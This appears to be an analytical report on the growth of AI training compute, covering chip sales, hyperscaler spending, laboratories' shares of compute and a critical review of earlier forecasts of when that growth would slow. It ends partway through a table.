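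GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, by contrast probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training follows pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text and other data. Reasoning models, which learn during post-training to work through a problem before answering, had shown that extra computation at this stage could improve results for much less money.

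A shortage of chips also helped limit the compute used to train GPT-5. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another such increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of that size would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving users. At the industry's trend of 5 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years, but GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. A model of 10^27 FLOP would therefore have been ahead of the trend, and its absence does not show that the trend had ended.

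Later estimates would show whether it has. If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, a run on that trend would need about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, has entries from April to November 2026 on chip sales, data centres and companies' spending on compute, but none with a new estimate for a single training run.

In autumn 2025, a forecaster named You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If the total compute of the largest run, including post-training, only doubles between Grok 4 and the start of 2027, it will have grown about 1.6 times a year, and hardware could account for roughly three quarters of that growth. But his forecast leaves out post-training compute, which was growing quickly. Epoch AI's researchers thought post-training could not keep growing that fast for much more than a year, and they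 expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

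## Since 2023: spending on AI chips and data centres

There is little evidence on single training runs after early 2025, but chip makers report revenue every quarter, so the growth of total AI computing power is easier to follow. The computing power of AI chips sold in a quarter grew at a rate of about 6 times a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Better hardware accounts for about 44% of the growth since 2024, roughly twice its share in the largest training runs. Its share is larger because the industry's total spending grew more slowly than the budgets for those runs, while chips improved at about the same rate in both cases.

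### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Most chip makers do not publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number sold by Nvidia, the largest seller, from the company's revenue. Nvidia reports what its data-centre division earns from computing products, and Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this comes from hardware. Epoch AI splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by its estimated average price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its Blackwell chips. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, that comes to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

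Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. According to its *AI chip sales*, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The evidence for other makers varies. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom, the company that arranges their production, by a price per chip based on component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed how many of its Trainium2 chips it deployed. The figures for Huawei come from outside analysts.

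Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is only 2% lower than Huang's, but it has about 15% fewer Blackwells, which are the faster chips, so it probably understates the computing power sold in 2025.

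The chip prices used in the calculation are less reliable than the revenue figures. If Epoch AI's price for a chip is too high, it counts too few chips and understates both the capacity sold and the performance per dollar by the same factor, but its estimate of total spending stays the same. Errors in prices therefore affect the estimate of hardware's contribution to growth and have almost no effect on the estimate of spending's contribution.

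### Growth in the capacity sold

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI published the two growth rates on 29 October 2026, according to its *AI chips*. The sixfold rate in 2023 reflects a rush to buy H100s after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since then, the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but this has not been established. Epoch AI found some evidence of a slowdown, but the change was not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter. Sales of other chips can also jump suddenly. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and their total computing power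 doubled because the newer chips were also faster.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

### Dividing the growth between hardware and spending

If capacity sold grows 2.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, spending must grow by 2.5 ÷ 1.49, or about 1.7 times. Hardware's share of the growth is ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5, or 44%. The 90% interval for performance per dollar, 1.36 to 1.66 times a year, gives a share between 34% and 55%. In a May 2026 newsletter, You used an older rate of about 1.3 times a year for chips' cost-effectiveness. That would lower hardware's share to 29% and require spending to grow 1.9 times a year.

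Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure (capex) at the large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, has grown at a fairly steady 70% a year, which favours the newer rate. Capex is in current dollars, but this makes little difference. Without correcting for inflation, performance per dollar grew 45% a year, which still implies that spending grew about 1.7 times a year. The match is encouraging, though capex also pays for buildings and power equipment, so it can grow at a different rate from spending on chips.

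Epoch AI also publishes estimates of quarterly spending on each type of chip. In 2025 dollars, they add up to $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Multiplying each quarter's spending by performance per dollar gives the capacity sold, so each year's growth in capacity can be divided between changes in spending and changes in performance per dollar.

| Period | Capacity sold, growth a year | Spending, growth a year | Performance per dollar, growth a year | Hardware share |
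|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 6.4 times | 6.6 times | 0.97 times | −2% |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 3.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.44 times | 29% |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.81 times | 57% |

Higher spending accounted for all of the growth in compute in 2023. Average performance per dollar was slightly lower at the end of the year than at the start. No chip had become worse value, but buyers had shifted towards H100s and away from a group of chips that includes Google's TPUs. TPUs look cheap in these data because Epoch AI prices them at their cost to Google.

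Hardware's share then rose because chips improved faster and spending grew more slowly. If spending had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the faster growth in performance per dollar in 2025 would have raised the share from 29% to 39%. If performance per dollar had grown only as fast as in 2024, the slowdown in spending would have raised the share from 29% to 45%. The slowdown in spending therefore mattered somewhat more than the better chips.

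The headline share of 44% combines two series that cover different periods and measure speed differently. The series for performance per dollar covers 2023 to 2025, while the 2.5-fold growth rate for capacity starts in 2024 and runs into 2026. The capacity series counts 8-bit operations, but the performance figure for Nvidia's GB300 is based on its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

The second mismatch is visible in the totals. In the spending data, chips sold in 2025 had 3.1 times the computing power of those sold in 2024, whereas You's newsletter gives 2.7 times. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, which is about 36% lower after allowing for the width of the numbers, reduces 3.1 to 2.7. With the same correction, capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar by 1.48 and spending by 1.76. Hardware's share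 is then 41%, so the mismatch has little effect on the headline figure.

Peak speed also doesn't measure everything buyers pay for. When a chip runs finished models, especially as agents on long tasks, its performance depends heavily on its memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for this work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Hardware improved faster than the split shows if it is measured by agentic work.

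### Capital expenditure and its share of output

Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it.

In April 2026 the four largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, planned to spend up to $725 billion between them that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). By November their plans totalled about $745 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian report on the third-quarter results, gives about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. These sums cover all capital expenditure, including Amazon's warehouses.

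Two of the companies spent less in the third quarter than analysts had expected. The Taiwanese news report *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (聯合新聞網, 2026) puts Microsoft's capex and finance leases at $45.2 billion, about 30% more than a year earlier but below the $50 billion the company had forecast. Microsoft blamed outside suppliers for delivering computing capacity late. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, against an expected $55.1 billion, and kept its plan for the year.

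Microsoft's results also show that total capex can understate growth in spending on computing equipment. About 75% of its capex went on short-lived assets such as processors and GPUs, up from 50% a year earlier. If those percentages apply to total capex, which rose by 30% to $45.2 billion, spending on these assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion.

Information on companies' spending plans for 2027 is incomplete. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company still expected a large increase and would give details with its fourth-quarter results. An article in 聯合新聞網 puts Alphabet's 2027 figure above $300 billion, but her quoted remarks contain no number. The same article gives $170 billion for Microsoft but applies it to the financial year ending in June 2027 in one place and to the calendar year in another, so it is hard to compare with the $175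 billion for 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the whole group will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027 if spending stays on trend, and spending in the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of that trend. Bank of America's estimate for 2027, which LaC News24 cites, is as high as $1,163 billion. If both figures cover the same companies, that would be about 50% above Epoch AI's figure for 2026, a slower increase than the usual 70%.

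Companies are borrowing to pay for the expansion. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027.

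Including other companies' investment, the world's capital spending on AI would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, according to an estimate from May 2026 (You, 2026). That is almost 1% of world output, or about 3% of US output, though some of the data centres are in other countries.

### How the leading laboratories outgrow the industry

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which is about threefold growth each year. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew about fourfold each year, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. It derived this estimate from the power figures by assuming which chips OpenAI used, so the two growth rates are not independent.

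OpenAI's spending offers a separate check on the estimate that its computing capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. News reports put its cloud computing bill for that year at $16 billion. If capacity grew by a constant percentage each month, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and the bill comes to roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is a normal rental price.

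The estimates for the five best-equipped laboratories at the end of 2025 are Epoch AI's, published with its AI Chip Users explorer. They are uncertain because Google and Meta do not say how they divide their chips between AI research and other uses. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
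|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five laboratories used about 38% of the world total. That total is a guess, because nobody knows how many of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were already running. The 38% figure is based on an assumed delay of three months between sale and use. With a delay of six months, only about 12 million would have been operating, and the five laboratories' share would be 51%. The estimates also leave out chips that cloud companies use to run the laboratories' models for their own customers. Including these could raise OpenAI's total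 by about 25%.

Other companies used the rest for work such as recommending posts and advertisements, generating video and running less advanced language models. A laboratory can therefore increase its computing capacity faster than the world's stock of chips grows, by renting capacity that someone else would have used. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the use of all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but the deal did not increase the world's total.

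Fast-growing revenue and new investment let the laboratories outbid other users. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Even so, most of the growth in a laboratory's computing capacity comes from the expansion of the whole industry. If a laboratory's capacity grows fourfold in a year while the world's stock of chips triples, the larger stock accounts for 79% of the laboratory's growth, measured in logarithms, and its larger share of that stock accounts for the other 21%. That second source of growth ends once the laboratories use most of the world's chips.

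Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute had grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold a year at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's 2025 spending included $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

For OpenAI, threefold growth in spending and fourfold growth in capacity imply a hardware share of about 21%, close to the 22% for the largest training runs and half the share for the industry. The comparison is rough because OpenAI rents its chips, and the rent includes the cloud company's profit. Rental prices can also rise while hardware improves. By May 2026, a shortage had raised the price of GPU-hours by about 30% since the start of the year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill,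 so part of that increase would go to higher prices rather than more capacity.

### From a company's budget to a training run

A laboratory's spending is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run, because most of its research compute goes to trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final training runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies for which they could estimate both.

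| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from each model's training compute, assuming a range of chip utilisation and a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, because the spending comes before the release.

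The shares are imprecise. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of the operations performed.

Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to spend relatively more on final training runs, because they can copy what has worked for others and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's figure fits this but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

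Final training runs account for about a tenth of research spending, so a developer could double its largest run by moving another tenth of that budget from experiments, without renting more chips. A developer's largest run can also shrink while its total compute grows. OpenAI's total capacity grew about 4.5 times during 2025, but research fell from roughly three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half of its compute in 2025, as more went to serving users. Its research compute therefore grew only about threefold, and the training run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

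## Earlier forecasts that growth would fall back to the pace of hardware

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers made several forecasts of how long training compute could keep growing faster than hardware improved. Most of the forecasts rested on the argument that budgets cannot outgrow the economy for ever, so growth in compute must eventually slow to about the pace of hardware. Growth had not slowed that much by mid-2025, when public data on large runs becomes sparse. The 3.4-month doubling that OpenAI had found ended when the largest runs cost a tiny fraction of the spending limits in the forecasts, and training compute went on growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year.

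The time left before spending reaches a limit depends on how much room the budget has and how fast the cost of a run rises:

years left = log10(spending limit ÷ current cost) ÷ (growth in compute − growth in price-performance)

Both growth rates are in orders of magnitude a year. The date depends on the logarithm of the limit, so when costs are rising quickly, a tenfold error in the limit shifts the date by only a year or two.

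### OpenAI and Carey in 2018

OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip, but it thought both limits were distant. The largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. Companies could also train on the many chips they were using to run finished models. OpenAI named no date or spending limit, but thought the trend could last "several more years".

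Two months later, Ryan Carey estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) how fast the cost of the largest experiment would rise. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute, which is equivalent to tenfold growth every 0.97 years, or 1.03 OOM a year. From AI Impacts he took two rates for the fall in the cost of computation, tenfold every 4 years over the long run and tenfold every 12 years more recently. Those rates offset 0.25 or 0.08 OOM of the yearly growth in compute, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.28 or 1.05 years.

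Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed the US government could spend at most $200 billion on one experiment, about 1% of GDP and roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. He set the limit for a private company at $20 billion, based on the research and development budgets of Amazon and Google. He also considered specialised hardware that would make computation 1,000 times cheaper on top of the normal trend.

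| Limit on one experiment | Years left if cost falls tenfold every 12 years | Years left if cost falls tenfold every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| $200 billion | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| $200 billion, with the 1,000-fold hardware gain | 7.7 | 9.3 |

Carey's own figures are 7% to 9% longer because in a footnote he mistakenly used 0.97, the number of years a tenfold rise takes, as the number of tenfold rises in a year. His conclusion still holds after the correction. Raising the government's limit to $2 trillion would extend the trend by only another 1.1 to 1.3 years. He wrote that economic output would have to grow tenfold or more every year to keep the trend going for much more than a decade.

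The trend ended before it reached either limit. The corrected arithmetic implies that, had the trend continued, an experiment would have cost $20 billion at some point in 2022. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about 1/250 of that at rental prices. Carey had called his dates upper bounds and said growth might stop sooner if large experiments proved less useful than expected.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident. Carey reports that Brockman told a US congressional committee he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology. At OpenAI's rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, training compute would grow about 145,000-fold in five years, but GPT-4 used only about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Training compute did not reach 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero's level until Grok 4 in July 2025, which is a doubling every eight months. At OpenAI's rate, it would have reached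 that level by early 2021.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum essay of March 2019, used Carey's method and estimated that private companies could sustain the growth for about two and a half more years. One reader objected that demand for huge numbers of processors would lead manufacturers to build more chip factories, perhaps without raising chip prices. The essay's author replied that cost per operation mattered more than production capacity. That is correct for a fixed budget. More factories can raise the world's computing power, as they have since 2023, but a developer who has reached a spending limit benefits only if chips get cheaper.

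### An apparent stall in 2021

Alex Lyzhov thought the fast growth was already over, so he did not estimate a limit. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), he calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the preceding three years. By 2021, a run that kept up with OpenAI's trend would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

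Whether growth had stalled depended heavily on one system, AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation assumed 600 versions of the program, each trained on 16 TPUs for 14 days, and put the training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to keep the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov used DeepMind's later paper, which describes 12 versions, each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, and got 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that carry them, and lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the first figure. Epoch AI now estimates 1.1 × 10^23.

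Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling had ended, but the pause did not last. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 about a year after his note appeared. Gemini Ultra passed 100 times GPT-3's compute in December 2023, about two and a half years later than the old trend implied. Runs of that size also cost less than he expected. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than 100 times GPT-3, at a reported cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. However, Epoch AI inferred the compute from that cost, so the true figure could be three times higher or lower.

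### Costs larger than the US economy

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated the cost of continuing OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. It used the rental price of Google's TPUs, about $450 for 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train, and a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million.

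If prices had stayed constant, one training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP by October 2024. By June 2026 it would have cost more than US GDP. Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already.

Lohn and Musser also considered falling prices. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027, only eleven months later than with constant prices. Chip supply would become a limit sooner. They guessed that 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, and calculated that by December 2025 a single run would need all of them for three years.

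Lohn and Musser extrapolated a trend that was already out of date. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, but also that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The two systems are 92 months apart, so that increase implies a doubling time of 4.8 months. They noticed that GPT-3 fell below the trend line and took this as a sign that growth might be slowing.

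They were therefore right that the trend would break, but growth slowed much less than they expected. They thought progress would depend more on better algorithms, and advised governments to invest in attracting and training researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. They also doubted whether developers could manage the traffic between processors in much larger training runs. As an illustration, they imagined a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and 7,600 GPUs running for a year. The real GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, used about half that compute and, if the leaked figures are right, the equivalent of about 6,500 GPUs running for a year.

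Their constant price also became too high. At that price, training Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $490 million. The difference comes partly from progress in chips and partly from the choice of Google's public rental price as the starting point.

### Epoch AI's return to Moore's law

In 2022, Epoch AI built a fuller model, starting from a doubling time of six months instead of OpenAI's 3.4 months. It projected compute directly rather than forecasting prices or budgets year by year, and assumed that growth would slow to its pre-2010 rate. To date the slowdown, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation under three sets of assumptions about hardware.

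| Scenario | Cost of computation falls tenfold in | Extra time from specialised hardware | Fast trend lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Very little | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

Epoch AI chose the weights by judgement. The durations agree with Carey's starting cost of $10 million and limit of $200 billion, which are 4.3 OOM apart. Doubling every six months is growth of 0.60 OOM a year, so costs rise by 0.52, 0.46 or 0.35 OOM a year in the three scenarios. At those rates, costs go from the starting cost to the limit in 8.3, 9.4 or 12.2 years. Adding the time from specialised hardware gives roughly 8, 12 and 18 years.

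The model then blends two growth rates. One is the rate since 2010. The other is an average of the rate Epoch AI had estimated for the years before 2010 and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling. Epoch AI included the 20-month figure, which it associated with Moore's law, because its own early data were too sparse to fix the rate precisely. The blended rate is a weighted geometric mean:

blended rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

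The weight w is 1 in 2022 and falls towards zero:

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (reversion date − 2022)²))

Finally, Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths. For each path, it randomly resampled the historical data to vary the two growth rates and drew a new reversion date from the weighted scenarios.

The table follows one path with a reversion date of 2030 and doubling times of 6 and 20 months.

| Year | Weight on the fast trend | Doubling time |
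|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.00 | 6.0 months |
| 2026 | 0.88 | 6.9 months |
| 2030 | 0.61 | 9.6 months |
| 2034 | 0.32 | 13.5 months |
| 2038 | 0.14 | 17.0 months |
| 2046 | 0.01 | 19.7 months |

Epoch AI describes the weight as one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61, and reaches one half about seventeen months later in this example. The error is small, and the exact date hardly matters because the pace changes so gradually.

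The published results contain a larger discrepancy. Median compute rises from 10^40.79 FLOP in 2070 to 10^43.32 in 2080, doubling about every 14 months. Growth should have fallen to the slow rate by then, because under the formula even a path with a reversion date of 2040 would be doubling about every 20 months. The formula gives a 14-month doubling time in the mid-2070s only if the reversion date is about 2055. Between 2050 and 2080, the median grows by a factor more than 400 times larger than it would if it doubled every 20 months.

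The printed equation for the path is also flawed, because it multiplies each year's blended rate by all the years since 2022, so a later slowdown reduces growth that has already happened. With a reversion date of 2030, compute would grow only 2.5-fold from 2030 to 2038. The published median rises more than 5,000-fold from 2030 to 2040, so the simulation presumably did not use the equation as printed. The figures for the distant future are hard to trust until someone reconciles the code with the formulas.

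The projection for 2025 is less affected, because little of the slowdown has happened by then. The median was 10^25.9 FLOP, with an upper bound of 10^26.14. Grok 4 used about 10^26.7, more than six times the median and 3.6 times the upper bound. The projection is closer if "2025" means the start of the year, when the record was still Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7, slightly below the median. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

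Extending the projection to July 2025 at its own rate gives a median of about 10^26.2 and an upper bound of about 10^26.5. Grok 4's estimated training compute is three times the median and 1.6 times the upper bound. Because that estimate is uncertain by more than a factor of 1.6, the projection was probably too low for 2025, but by less than the simple comparison suggests.

### A $380 million run in 2025

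Epoch AI's 2023 cost study, by Ben Cottier, forecast spending instead of compute. Cottier took 1% of US GDP in 2021, or $233 billion, as an important threshold for the cost of a single training run, though he was very unsure of the true limit. The most expensive run to date in his study was Minerva, a 2022 Google language model, at $3.27 million. Starting from that cost, spending would reach the threshold in 2032 if it grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, the trend for all systems, or in 2047 if it grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the trend for large systems.

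Cottier trusted neither extrapolation because he thought that his method understated costs and that spending growth would slow. He adjusted for both, partly by intuition. His independent estimate was that the largest run in 2025 would cost $200 million and that the cost would grow by 0.3 OOM a year, reaching $233 billion in 2036. His final forecast for 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. With growth of 0.2 OOM (about 1.6 times) a year, the cost would reach $233 billion in 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062.

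Cottier's forecast of $380 million for January 2025 was good. At his growth rate, it rises to about $480 million by July, close to the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 cost. Epoch AI bases its estimate on 246 million hours of H100 time, and gets the same total from rental prices as from the chips' loss of value plus electricity. The match is partly luck, since the number of chip-hours rests on vague statements by xAI. Still, Cottier's judgement was far more accurate than an extrapolation from his data. Extending Minerva's cost at 0.49 OOM a year gives only about $55 million for the start of 2025.

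Nobody can yet test the growth rate he assumed for later years. Epoch AI's dashboard shows growth of 3.5 times a year, more than twice his rate, but that figure describes past growth. On his path, a training run would cost about $900 million in November 2026, and no published estimate of a single run's cost can be compared with that figure.

### Growth rates, limits and dates

| Forecast | Growth assumed | Hardware progress assumed | Spending limit | When growth slows or reaches the limit |
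|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute, 11.5 times a year | No rate given | None given | Not for several years |
| Carey, 2018 | Compute, 10.8 times a year | Tenfold in 4 to 12 years | $20 billion or $200 billion | 2022 to 2024, or up to 2028 with special hardware |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | None; growth had stalled | None | None | 2018 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Compute, 11.5 times a year | None, or a doubling every 2 to 4 years | US GDP as an outer bound | By about 2024 |
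| Epoch AI, 2022 | Compute, 4 times a year | Tenfold in 4, 7 or 12 years | About $200 billion, implied | About 2030, 2034 or 2040 |
| Cottier, 2023 | Cost, 1.6 times a year | Included in cost | $233 billion | 2040 |

The arithmetic behind these forecasts still holds. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a single run would reach Carey's $200 billion in the spring of 2030. OpenAI's reassurance is less convincing now. The $1 trillion it cited in 2018 as the world's whole hardware budget is close to what companies now invest in AI alone, and Epoch AI argues that building computing capacity much faster than they do now would require dramatic economic changes.

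The early dates were wrong mainly because OpenAI's growth rate came from an exceptional few years. Even with the rate corrected to 4.2 times a year, and the cost of computation falling tenfold in seven years, Carey's method predicts a $20 billion training run in mid-2025, about 40 times the cost of Grok 4. This is because the method starts from AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally large.

Carey's limit for private companies was too low in one respect, because they now spend more than he thought possible. Anthropic's computing bill reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But he also assumed that a company could put its whole research budget into one experiment, which made the limit too high. If final training runs took about a tenth of research spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a company would need a research budget of about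 $200 billion a year to fund a $20 billion run.

The assumed rate of hardware progress has little effect on when a budget runs out, but it largely determines how fast compute can grow afterwards. If the cost of compute falls tenfold every 12, 7 or 4 years, compute per dollar doubles every 3.6, 2.1 or 1.2 years. The middle rate, 1.39 times a year, is closest to what researchers have measured for AI chips, yet Epoch AI gave it a weight of only 0.20. In the bearish scenario, which it weighted at 0.75, compute still ends up doubling every 20 months, although compute per dollar takes 43 months to double. Budgets would have to keep growing by about 25% a year to make up the difference, but under the model's assumptions such growth must end. Epoch AI recognised part of the problem, calling its results projections rather than predictions and warning that if Moore's law broke down, compute would double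 much more slowly than every 20 months once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

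## The doubling time if budgets stopped outgrowing the economy

If budgets for training runs grew no faster than the economy, training compute would eventually double about every two years, as long as hardware kept improving at its recent pace. It now doubles about every five months. The slowdown would take several years, because developers would still have the chips they had already bought and could devote more of them to their largest runs.

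### Doubling times at different rates of hardware progress

With a flat budget, compute grows at the same rate as price-performance. The table applies this to four measured rates of hardware progress and also shows the effect of a budget that grows 3% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy.

| Hardware gain a year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time, flat budget | Doubling time, budget growing 3% a year | Growth in ten years, flat budget |
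|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 times | Epoch AI, long-run rate for AI chips | 2.6 years | 2.4 years | 14-fold |
| 1.37 times | MIT group, best GPU of each year | 2.2 years | 2.0 years | 23-fold |
| 1.41 times | MIT group, 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.0 years | 1.9 years | 31-fold |
| 1.49 times | Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 54-fold |

If budgets grew 3% a year, better hardware would account for 90% to 93% of the growth in training compute, compared with a fifth to a quarter in the largest runs since 2018. A tenfold increase in training compute takes 17 months at the current growth rate of 5 times a year, but would take 6.7 years at 1.41 times a year.

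The hardware rate matters more than the small rise in budgets. After ten years, the fastest rate in the table gives almost four times as much compute as the slowest, while budget growth of 3% a year adds 34%. Inflation also has a small effect. The MIT group's rates are in current dollars, so if a budget kept pace with inflation of 2.5% a year, the doubling time would fall from 2.0 years to 1.9.

### Why growth would slow gradually

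A training run can use chips from earlier years as well as new ones, so its size depends on the installed stock. In a hypothetical example, the computing power bought each year has long grown by a factor of 2.5 annually and has just reached 100 units. Purchases were 40 units the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, so the stock is 167 units if owners have retired nothing. Annual spending then stops growing, while price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year.

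| Years after the freeze | Units bought | Stock, no chips retired | Growth | Stock, chips retired after five years | Growth |
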